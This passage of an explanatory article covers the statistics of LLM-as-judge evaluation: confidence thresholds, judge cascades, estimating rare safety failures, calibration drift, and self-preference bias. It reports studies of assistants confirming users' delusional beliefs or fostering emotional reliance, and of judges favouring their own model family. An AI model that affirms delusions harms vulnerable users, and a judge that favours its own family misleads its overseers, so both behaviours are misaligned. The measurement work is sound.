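To choose a threshold, Jung and colleagues start with the strictest one and calculate an upper bound on the judge's rate of disagreement with people, using the same binomial reasoning as above. They lower the threshold step by step and stop when the bound exceeds the allowed rate. With their settings, at least 90% of calibration samples should produce a threshold that keeps disagreement within the allowed rate.

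The method also works with a chain of judges. Mistral-7B, a small model, judges every item first. Items on which its confidence is below a threshold go to GPT-3.5, and items on which GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low go to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the item gets no automatic verdict. Each judge has its own threshold, fitted on the items that earlier judges passed on, and the permitted 10% chance of failure is divided among the three.

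Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of three datasets, using about 400 to 500 labelled comparisons for calibration. The last column gives results for GPT-4 alone, with a threshold chosen from observed agreement without allowing for chance.

| Dataset | Required agreement | Automatic-decision rate | Runs that kept the promise | Runs that kept it without the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
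| TL;DR (summaries of online posts) | 90% | 56% | 91% | 48% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63% | 91% | 54% |
| Auto-J (chat answers, ties allowed) | 80% | 43% | 90% | 57% |

Choosing a threshold from observed agreement thus has only about an even chance of working, even with hundreds of labels. Using the bound only slightly reduced the share of items decided automatically here, since the simpler method's shares were 58%, 61% and 43%.

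The judge decided far fewer comparisons when the required agreement was higher. In another Chatbot Arena test, where the calibration and test comparisons involved different models, it decided 91% of comparisons automatically at a required agreement of 75%, 72% at 80%, 55% at 85% and 32% at 90%.

GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the accepted decisions on Chatbot Arena, but the chain still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item, because each judge had to answer five times. With one answer per judge, the chain cost 66% as much as GPT-4 alone, and the share of items decided automatically fell only from 63% to 61%.

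The items the judges declined were also harder for people. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on those items, compared with 90% on the accepted items. A single person's label is therefore less reliable on the items the team sends to people.

### Disputes over the guarantee

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) show in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that agreement sometimes doesn't rise with confidence, contrary to what Jung and colleagues expect. They reran the method with newer judges and a required agreement of 85%. One chain of judges reached that level in about 90% of runs on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, but in only 74% on TL;DR and 47% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A small neural network trained to rank the verdicts raised the HH-RLHF figure only to 52%, and it needed about 3,000 extra training examples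 for each dataset.

A dip in agreement probably isn't the whole explanation. The invented team's raw scores contain such a dip. The judge is most confident about the highest bin, then the second-highest, then the lowest, and accepting these in turn gives agreement of 95%, 85% and 88%. The step-by-step test would stop after the highest bin and let the judge decide only 20% of the answers, so the team would accept fewer verdicts but the promise would hold. A test that skipped failed thresholds and carried on could break the promise. With one simpler confidence measure, Jin and colleagues' chain broke the promise on HH-RLHF in all 1,000 runs, which suggests a problem with the test itself or with how they applied it.

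*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee so that the judge can decide more items. The method has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averages the probabilities, so a verdict that depends on the order gets low confidence. It then looks for the lowest confidence threshold at which the accepted verdicts total at least 1, where each correct verdict adds α and each wrong one subtracts 1 − α.

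For the invented team's 80 fails, with α at 0.15, the 70 correct verdicts add 10.5 and the ten wrong ones subtract 8.5. The total is 2, so this rule accepts the fails that the binomial test rejected. The rules differ because SCOPE's guarantee holds on average over many calibration samples, and a particular team's threshold may still let through too many errors.

With a 10% error limit, SCOPE's average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-70B decided 7% of MT-Bench comparisons at a 5% limit, 54% at a 10% limit and 79% at a 15% limit.

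However, even the average guarantee can fail. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to the threshold rule that SCOPE uses. Accepting another item can move the total up or down, so a scan of every threshold can pick one that passed by luck. The paper's fix starts from a threshold certified on separate labels and moves only a limited distance beyond it. This method needs more labels and often accepts few more items than the starting threshold.

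When a team has few labels, a threshold chosen from a lower confidence bound is less likely to break an accuracy limit than one chosen from observed accuracy. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a chain in which Jev, a cheap model that returns only probabilities, escalates some items to GPT-6. They allowed the chain to be at most two points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. With about 100 labels, a threshold chosen from observed accuracy broke that limit about 45% of the time, while one chosen from a lower confidence bound broke it about 5% of the time. On 570 new comparisons, the chain with the bound matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of them and so saved only a quarter of the cost.

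### When a second judge repeats the mistake

Escalating an item to a second judge helps only if the second judge is right where the first is wrong. On JudgeBench, where a judge often has to work out the correct answer, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found much less benefit when judges scored answers against rubrics. When the second judge was a fast, low-priced model, chains that began with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

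They also gave three such models the 84 items on which Jev had made its most confident errors. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. The human raters had disagreed about many of these items.

When a judge's verdict is uncertain, extra evidence may help more than another opinion. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes that a judge of factual answers should then look up evidence, and flag the item for a person only if its verdict is still uncertain.

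### Groups that the average hides

The guarantee covers accepted items as a whole, provided they resemble the calibration set. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 fails are about tax, and the judge is wrong on half of them. If it is right on 92% of the others, overall agreement is still 87.8%. The 80 labelled fails would include only about eight tax questions, so the team could easily miss the problem.

Li and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge. They chose one threshold from 96 labelled comparisons, of which only 32 came from JudgeBench. On new items, the chain was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 alone on RewardBench, but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench. A separate threshold for each group would reduce this risk, but would require enough labels from every group.

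A higher threshold may not help if the judge is confidently wrong. In another of their tests, Jev's error rate at a confidence of 0.9 or more was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. On general answers with no reference text, Jev's average confidence was 0.91, but its confidence didn't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones at all.

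### Auditing accepted verdicts

Once the system is running, people review only the escalated items. If the judge confidently fails a good answer, nobody reviews it, and the team's records contain no sign of the error. People therefore also need to label a random sample of the judge's accepted verdicts. Customer complaints can't replace this, because customers are unlikely to complain about a good answer they never received.

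If the invented team audited 50 accepted fails a week, it would typically find about six that people would have passed. After ten weeks it would have 500 more labelled fails. With the original 80, that would be about enough to support the 85% promise. The team should decide in advance when to test the promise, because checking every week and stopping at the first success makes a lucky result more likely. It should also sample at a higher rate from groups where mistakes are serious, then reweight the results to correct for this.

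### Why labels on escalated items give a biased average

Human labels on escalated items can give a misleading estimate of how good the system is, because the judge selected those items. If the team accepts the judge's fails and has people label all 6,000 passes, they will approve 4,500 of them, or 75%, although they would approve only 50% of all the answers.

The bias depends on which items the team sends to people. If the team let the judge decide the three bins in the second row of the table, people would label only the other two bins, and those labels would average 65%.

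Adding the accepted verdicts doesn't fully solve the problem. Counting all 4,000 fails as bad gives a pass rate of 4,500 / 10,000, or 45%, which is 5 points too low because the judge wrongly failed 500 good answers. The team can estimate that number by auditing a random sample of the fails, then weight the share of good answers in each group by the group's size, as in stratified sampling. With all the passes labelled and 100 fails audited, the 95% interval for these 10,000 answers is plus or minus 2.6 points. A team that can't label every pass can label a random sample of those too.

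## Measuring rare failures

Auditing 50 accepted verdicts a week works when one verdict in eight is wrong, but safety teams often look for failures that occur in at most one in a thousand conversations, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion. At a rate of one in a thousand, a random sample of 50 conversations would contain no failures 95% of the time. These failures still matter because even a very unlikely event becomes almost certain if enough people use the system, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

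### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the team's system has now held a million conversations, and people would find dangerous advice in 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. The team builds a new judge to flag such advice. Its sensitivity, now the share of failures it flags, is 0.95. Its specificity, now the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged, is 0.99. Both are much higher than the earlier judge's.

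| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The raw rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8.7% of the flags are right. A flag is strong evidence of a failure, with a likelihood ratio of 95. But the odds of a failure start at 1 to 999, so by Bayes' rule a flag raises them only to about 1 to 10.5. The judge is 99.0% accurate, while a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

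False alarms cause almost all the overstatement. In the next table, sensitivity stays at 0.95 and only the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity) varies.

| False-alarm rate | Conversations flagged | Flags that are right | Raw rate divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,940 | 8.7% | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,949 | 49% | 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 1,050 | 90% | 1.05 |

Sensitivity affects the raw rate much less. If it fell to 0.50, the judge would miss half the failures, but flags would drop only from 10,940 to 10,490. The raw rate is also a poor guide to progress. If the team eliminated every failure, the judge would still flag 10,000 conversations, so the raw rate would fall by only 9%.

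*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of each day's views go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest's engineers tune the model's prompt to produce as few false alarms as possible while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum.

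### Why the usual estimates need so many labels

With exact error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the true rate, (0.01094 − 0.01) / 0.94 = 0.1%. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one changes the result a lot. If the team estimated the false-alarm rate as 1.05% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.047%, less than half the true rate. With an estimate of 1.1%, the corrected rate would be slightly negative.

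To estimate a false-alarm rate of about 1% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0005², or about 152,000, harmless conversations. Even then, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.15%. With only 500 labeled harmless conversations, the margin of error on the false-alarm rate would be about 0.9 percentage points, nine times the failure rate the team is trying to measure.

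Dobi and colleagues correct their rate only if the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or if the model's results drift too far from people's. This is reasonable, but a team still has to show that its false-alarm rate is low enough. For a measured rate of 0.1%, the limit would be 0.01%, and showing that the judge meets it would take about 30,000 labelled harmless items with no false alarms.

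The prediction-powered estimate doesn't solve the problem either. If the judge's scores were given full weight, the estimate's variance would be about ten times that of an estimate from the human labels alone, because the judge's errors are ten times as common as the failures. With the best weight, using the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 8%.

Ignoring the judge and having people label a simple random sample is no better. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a sample of 500 conversations would contain no failures 61% of the time and exactly one 30% of the time, so the team would usually estimate the rate as either zero or twice its true value. Measuring the rate to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 96,000 labels.

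### Checking flagged and unflagged items separately

The judge is still useful because the 1.1% of conversations it flags contain 95% of the failures. The team can therefore use stratified sampling, drawing separate samples from the flagged and unflagged conversations.

Suppose people label 500 flagged conversations chosen at random and find 43 real failures, or 8.6%. Applied to all 10,940 flags, that rate implies that the judge caught about 940 failures, with a 95% interval from roughly 700 to 1,250.

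The team also has to find out how many failures the judge missed. The 989,060 unflagged conversations contain 50 failures, or about one in 20,000. If people label 5,000 of these conversations at random, they have a 78% chance of finding no failures, so finding none doesn't show that the judge missed none. If a share q of the unflagged conversations were failures, the chance of finding none among n would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So if a random sample of n conversations contains no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate among unflagged conversations is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

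With 5,000 clean labels, the upper limit on the failure rate among unflagged conversations is 3 / 5,000 = 0.06%. At that rate, the 989,060 unflagged conversations would contain 593 missed failures. Combining both samples, the team can say with at least 90% confidence that the total number of failures is between about 700 and 1,840. The unflagged sample is ten times the size of the flagged one but leaves more uncertainty. The team can't be sure that the judge is sensitive, since 593 missed failures would mean that it catches only about 61% of them.

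The team might also find one failure among the 5,000. It would then estimate that the judge had missed about 200, four times the true number of 50, and the 95% upper limit would rise to about 940. To bring the limit below 100, people would have to label about 30,000 unflagged conversations without finding a failure, but a sample that large would probably include at least one of the 50.

More automated scoring doesn't help, because the judge has already scored every conversation and the team needs to measure the failures it missed among those it didn't flag. If the judge scored ten million conversations and people still labelled only 5,000 of the unflagged ones and found no failures, the judge could still have missed nearly 6,000.

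*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) reports a similar check on 124,757 discussions from the software-development site GitHub. A language model labelled every discussion as toxic or not, and a second model selected 1,874 whose labels were most likely to be wrong. People reviewed those and changed 169 labels, which brought the total to 946 toxic discussions, or 0.76% of the dataset.

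Reviewers then read 4,800 discussions drawn at random from the roughly 122,000 that the first model had labelled non-toxic and the second had not selected. They found four toxic ones (0.083%), which implies about 100 missed cases in the whole pool, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 260. The missed cases are about a tenth of all the toxic discussions, and could be more than a fifth. Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that their method misses very few toxic discussions is therefore true only as a share of the pool.

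Reviewing the 1,874 selected discussions took about 16 hours of work. At that pace, labelling 152,000 conversations for the Rogan-Gladen correction would take about 1,300 hours.

### Looking where failures are more likely

If the judge returns a score, the team can sample suspicious unflagged items more often and then reweight the results. Dobi and colleagues select each item with a probability roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from a separate model. They add a small constant to the risk score so that even the safest-looking item has some chance of selection. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

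Relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation where 0.5% of items were violations, weighting by the score made the interval 46% narrower than weighting by views alone. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Items with low scores were so unlikely to be sampled that the few selected carried very large weights.

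*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with methods that make failures more common and then correct for it. When the amplified failures differed greatly from natural ones, some estimates fell far below the true count. Others rose far above it because a single rare failure dominated the result. Direct sampling with the same number of labels was hardly better, since it found no failures in most of the tested models. For the team, this means that weighted sampling reduces the number of labels needed to find failures the judge nearly flagged, but failures it scores as completely safe still take many labels to find.

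### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

The best-known published rates of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

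(The message figure in the second row also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be more than 560,000 people. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially, and warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when events are so rare. It also says that detecting a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false alarms, as in testing for a rare disease.

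OpenAI gave no error rates or intervals for the figures, so readers can't tell how accurate they are. A false-alarm rate of 0.07% of users per week would produce the whole psychosis figure, and even a very low false-alarm rate per message could have that effect. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, the average user sends 50 messages a week, and one flag is enough to count a user. The detector would then wrongly count about 0.05% of users every week. Missed cases would make the figures too low.

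Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 of the model's responses in serious situations. Their ratings are evidence about how well ChatGPT replies, but they don't verify how often such situations arise. The rates are best read as what OpenAI's detection system found under its own definitions. They aren't diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

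Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) gave much more detail about their method in *Who's in Charge?*. The study, led by an Anthropic researcher, looked for conversations in which the assistant could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 and selected 110,233 of them (7.35%) for Claude Opus 4.5 to rate for severity. Opus found severe "reality distortion potential", such as confirming a delusional belief, in about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of all the screened conversations.

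With so many conversations, sampling error is only about 0.004 points either way. But that interval describes how often Opus would give this rating, and there is much less evidence that people would agree with it. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure counts Opus as agreeing even when it rates a moderate case as severe, an error that would inflate the severe rate.

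If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, that would add about 1,100 false alarms, nearly the whole published figure. Fifty labelled conversations are too few to rule this out. Even if all 50 had been ordinary screened conversations and Opus had wrongly rated none of them as severe, the rule of three would only limit the false-alarm rate to 6%, with 95% confidence. In fact, the 50 came from conversations on which users had given feedback, and the researchers included extra cases that a model had rated as severe. Such a sample is sensible for testing whether a judge recognises severe cases, but it reveals little about false alarms in ordinary traffic.

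The screening step may also have missed cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated as moderate or severe on at least one scale. The test compared Haiku only with Opus, so it couldn't detect cases that both missed.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortions had actually occurred, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these rates are probably lower bounds, because people who later regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms could still make the rates too high.

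The study's comparisons between topics are more reliable than its overall rates. Opus found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software development. If Opus raised false alarms at the same rate in every topic, they couldn't produce a gap that large, but it may well raise more of them in emotional conversations.

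### Rates per 100,000 replies

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used automated graders to measure how often OpenAI's models give replies that break the company's rules. For GPT-5.4, they report 3.7 failures per 100,000 replies on self-harm, 5.2 on mental health and 32.1 on emotional reliance. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but the researchers acknowledge that they may be imperfect. Wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 27,000 would produce the whole self-harm figure.

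The main aim was to forecast these rates before release by having a new model write replies to old conversations. Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with the rates measured after release. The same graders produced both sets of rates, so the correlation is evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but it doesn't test the graders.

The researchers also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 replies, which let them rule out new kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000. A catastrophic failure could be far rarer. If one occurred once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing none.

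## When a calibration no longer holds

Human labels are too expensive to collect again after every change, so teams often measure a judge once and apply the result to the next version of a system, the next month's questions or a rival model. A team that does this has to assume that something about the judge stays the same. It has two options:

- The judge's error rates stay fixed, so it still passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction relies on this.
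- The meaning of a verdict stays fixed, so a passed answer is still 75% likely to be good and a failed one 12.5%. Calibration maps rely on this, and so does the tuned prediction-powered estimate when its labels come from another system.

With an imperfect judge, these can't both be true once the share of good answers changes.

### A change in the share of good answers

Suppose the hypothetical team builds a new system with a true rate of 80%, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge passes 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 78% of the new answers. The team has no human labels for these answers, so it uses the 200 labels from the old system, which had a true rate of 50%.

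| What the team carries over | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Old pass and fail probabilities | 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 | 61% |
| Old average error of +10 points | 0.78 − 0.10 | 68% |
| Old error rates (Rogan-Gladen) | (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 | 80% |

Only the Rogan-Gladen correction is right. A passed answer from the new system is 92% likely to be good, and a failed one is 36% likely to be good. The judge's average error has changed too, from 10 points too high to 2 points too low.

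All three estimates start from the old true rate of 50% and add the 18-point rise in the raw rate, multiplied by the weight each method gives the judge. The weights are 0.625, 1 and 1/J, which is 1.67 here. Fiedler shows that an estimate of this form must use 1/J to be unbiased when the labels come from a different model. Prediction-powered estimates are therefore biased in this case, because the weights that make them precise with fresh labels are smaller than 1/J.

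Decisions about single answers also become less reliable. The team might let the judge reject answers without review because 87.5% of its fail verdicts were correct on the old system, but only 64% would be correct on the new one.

If only the base rate of good answers has changed, the team can correct its calibration map without new labels. It first estimates the new base rate with the Rogan-Gladen correction. Here the base rate has risen from 50% to 80%, which moves the odds that an answer is good from 1:1 to 4:1, so the team multiplies the odds for every score by four. A score that used to mean a 55% chance of approval now means an 83% chance.

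Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of shift with the same judge. They kept the true share of good answers at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% among the 200 labelled answers, repeating each setting 10,000 times. The Rogan-Gladen correction stayed unbiased throughout, while the other methods were biased whenever the two shares differed. If 25% of the labelled answers were good, the formulas would estimate the true 50% as 32% using the old pass and fail probabilities, and as 40% using the old average error. Because the simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed, it tests the arithmetic but not whether real judges' error rates stay fixed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's length or style, or the type of prompt, could change those rates.

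### A change in the judge's errors

If the new system's wrong answers are also more persuasive, so that the judge passes 50% of them instead of 30%, the raw rate becomes 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 82%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives (0.82 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 87%, which overstates the new system's true rate by 7 points. The uncorrected rate is only 2 points too high because the wrong passes and wrong fails happen to nearly cancel.

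Fiedler derives a formula for the error when a team applies one system's calibration to another:

error = [θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity] / J

Here θ is the new system's true rate and J describes the judge's performance on the old system. Specificity fell by 0.20, so the error is 0.2 × 0.20 / 0.60, or 6.7 points. For a strong system, a change in sensitivity matters much more than an equal change in specificity, because most of the system's answers are good. If the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.80, perhaps because the new system writes in an unfamiliar style, the corrected rate would be 13 points too low.

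A calibration can also stop holding while J stays the same. If sensitivity rose to 1.00 and specificity fell to 0.60, J would still be 0.60, but the corrected rate would be 17 percentage points too high whatever the true rate was.

### One calibration for two models

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. A judge then read each model's reasoning, without the final choice, and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. In the shared version, Fiedler measured the judge's errors only on Qwen's answers, as a team might if it had labels for its current model but none for a challenger.

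The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Label sets | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | – | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw rates | 0 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | 1 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | 2 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
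| Tuned prediction-powered, separate | 1, split between the models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate | 2 | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. Most of the gap in the judge's J (0.38 for Qwen, 0.09 for Gemma) came from sensitivity. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and the shared correction treated the extra rejections as evidence that Gemma's answers were wrong. Dividing by Qwen's J then made this error 2.6 times as large.

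Checking J would have revealed the problem in biology. The mathematics result is more worrying because J looked acceptable, at 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The two models were practically tied, but the shared correction gave Qwen an apparently clear lead and was less accurate than the raw rates. With the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, the J values were even closer, at 0.64 and 0.67, but the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 points behind Qwen, with an interval from −10.6 to −1.0.

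Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have caught more of these failures than comparing J. In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.89 for Gemma and 0.95 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. On engineering questions, the shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. The interval for the difference in J again included zero, but specificity clearly differed (0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen). Neither comparison would have flagged Gemma 4 31B in mathematics, where the result was so close that a difference in sensitivity too small to detect was enough to make it misleading.

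Labeling answers from each model fixed the mathematics comparison without requiring more labels in total. Splitting one set of labels between the two models gave an estimate close to zero, with an interval only slightly wider than the misleading one. However, this approach requires new labels for every new model, while a shared calibration does not. A team that wants 200 labels for each of ten models needs 2,000.

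Separate labels worked less well in biology. The prediction-powered estimates had the right sign but overstated the difference, and their intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler attributes this to the judge's poor quality, but that alone shouldn't bias this kind of estimate, so an unlucky draw may be part of the explanation. The labels for both budgets came from the same third of the questions, so an unrepresentative third would have skewed the estimates at both.

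### When the judge changes

A team may also change the judge, or the judge's provider may change it without notice. Suppose an update lowers the invented judge's sensitivity to 0.85 and raises its specificity to 0.80. The new judge is better, with a J of 0.65, but it passes only 52.5% of the old system's answers. The old correction would then give an estimate of 37.5%, and the team would think that a system it hadn't changed had become 12.5 points worse.

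The calibration is easiest to repair when only the judge has changed. The answers are the same, so their human labels still apply, and the team just needs to run the new judge on the 200 labelled answers and recalculate its error rates.

Newer judges aren't reliably stricter, or even better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by about three quarters of one. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. In the three pairs of open-weight models, 37% to 59% of the proposals in the old version's top 30% dropped out of it under the new one. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, but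 the version change added 12 to 35 percentage points. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found much the same on four sets of judgements. Among the upgrades they tested, only moving from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 4-billion one reliably improved accuracy.

If the new judge is only harsher or more lenient than the old one, a new calibration map is enough. If it ranks the answers differently, no map can restore the old order, and the team has to score its old answers again with the new judge before comparing them with new ones. If the new judge gives most answers the same score, the team shouldn't use it.

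Zhang and Yang propose telling these cases apart before the switch, using about 200 scoring calls on items of known quality. They set the cut-offs after seeing some of their data, though the same cut-offs then gave sensible diagnoses for two further pairs of models. A small, specially built set of items can give a misleading estimate of the size of a shift. GPT-5.5 looked stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 test items and by 0.73 on the wider pool.

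Rewording the judge's instructions can have a larger effect than replacing the model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, told Gemini 3.1 Pro to reserve top marks for flawless work, and its overall scores for summaries fell by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised them by only 0.05. *PromptOps* (2026) adds that revising a prompt to fix known mistakes can introduce errors on cases the judge used to handle well, so a team should rerun all its labelled items, not only the ones it meant to fix. It also points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people when users start asking about different things.

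### Judges that favour their own family

A judge's error rates often differ when it scores models from its own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often judges wrongly passed answers on criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passed a test. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to do so when the answer was their own. GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to do so on coding problems, although it made few errors there and was right 97% of the time overall. Several other judges showed no clear bias.

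If the invented judge's false-pass rate rose by half, from 30% to 45%, the judge would pass 67.5% of the answers when the true rate was 50%. A correction based on another model family's answers would then estimate the true rate at 62.5%.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may favour its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. It used four families of older open-weight models, and no judge saw its own answers. Each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. The simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others, made Qwen look very biased and Yi hardly biased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

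Judges also predicted text from their own model family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the estimated preference for such text by 61%. Familiarity may explain much of the preference, but the evidence is only correlational. This explanation would fit the results of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers in which every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

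Self-preference bias varies in size and even direction. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were only modestly lenient towards models from their own families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. A team therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a standard amount. It doesn't need to if it has human labels for each system, because the judge's measured error rates for that system will then reflect the bias.

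Using judges from several families also helps. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference without removing it.

### Choosing answers by their scores

If a team starts using the judge to improve the system, for example by generating several answers and sending the one with the best score, a given score becomes weaker evidence that an answer is good.

Suppose the system answers 90% of easy questions well and 10% of hard ones, and half of the questions are of each kind. With one answer per question, the true rate of good answers is 50%, and a passed answer is 75% likely to be good, as before. If the system instead retries each question until the judge passes an answer, and the judge's error rates are the same on every attempt, 96% of the passed answers to easy questions are good, but only 25% of those to hard questions are. Hard questions now account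 for half of the passed answers, up from 30%, so the chance that a passed answer is good falls from 75% to 61%.

The system has improved, with 61% of the answers it sends now good, up from 50%. But the raw rate has risen from 60% to 100%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an impossible 117%. The old pass probability is also wrong, though by less. To find the new true rate, people have to label a random sample of the answers the system sends.

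Choosing answers by score may also help less than the judge's overall correlation with reference scores suggests. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from the judge recognising which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help it choose between answers to one prompt. Picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. Two thirds of the pairs had tied scores, and asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked much better.

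Choosing by score can also favour answers that merely look right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this on programming problems. It reports that, with judges from several model families, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 programs created a gap between the judge's approval and the results of unit tests.

The same problem affects a team that tests several versions of a system and keeps the best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the winner's measured gain overstates its real one when all the versions are tested on fresh data:

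overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

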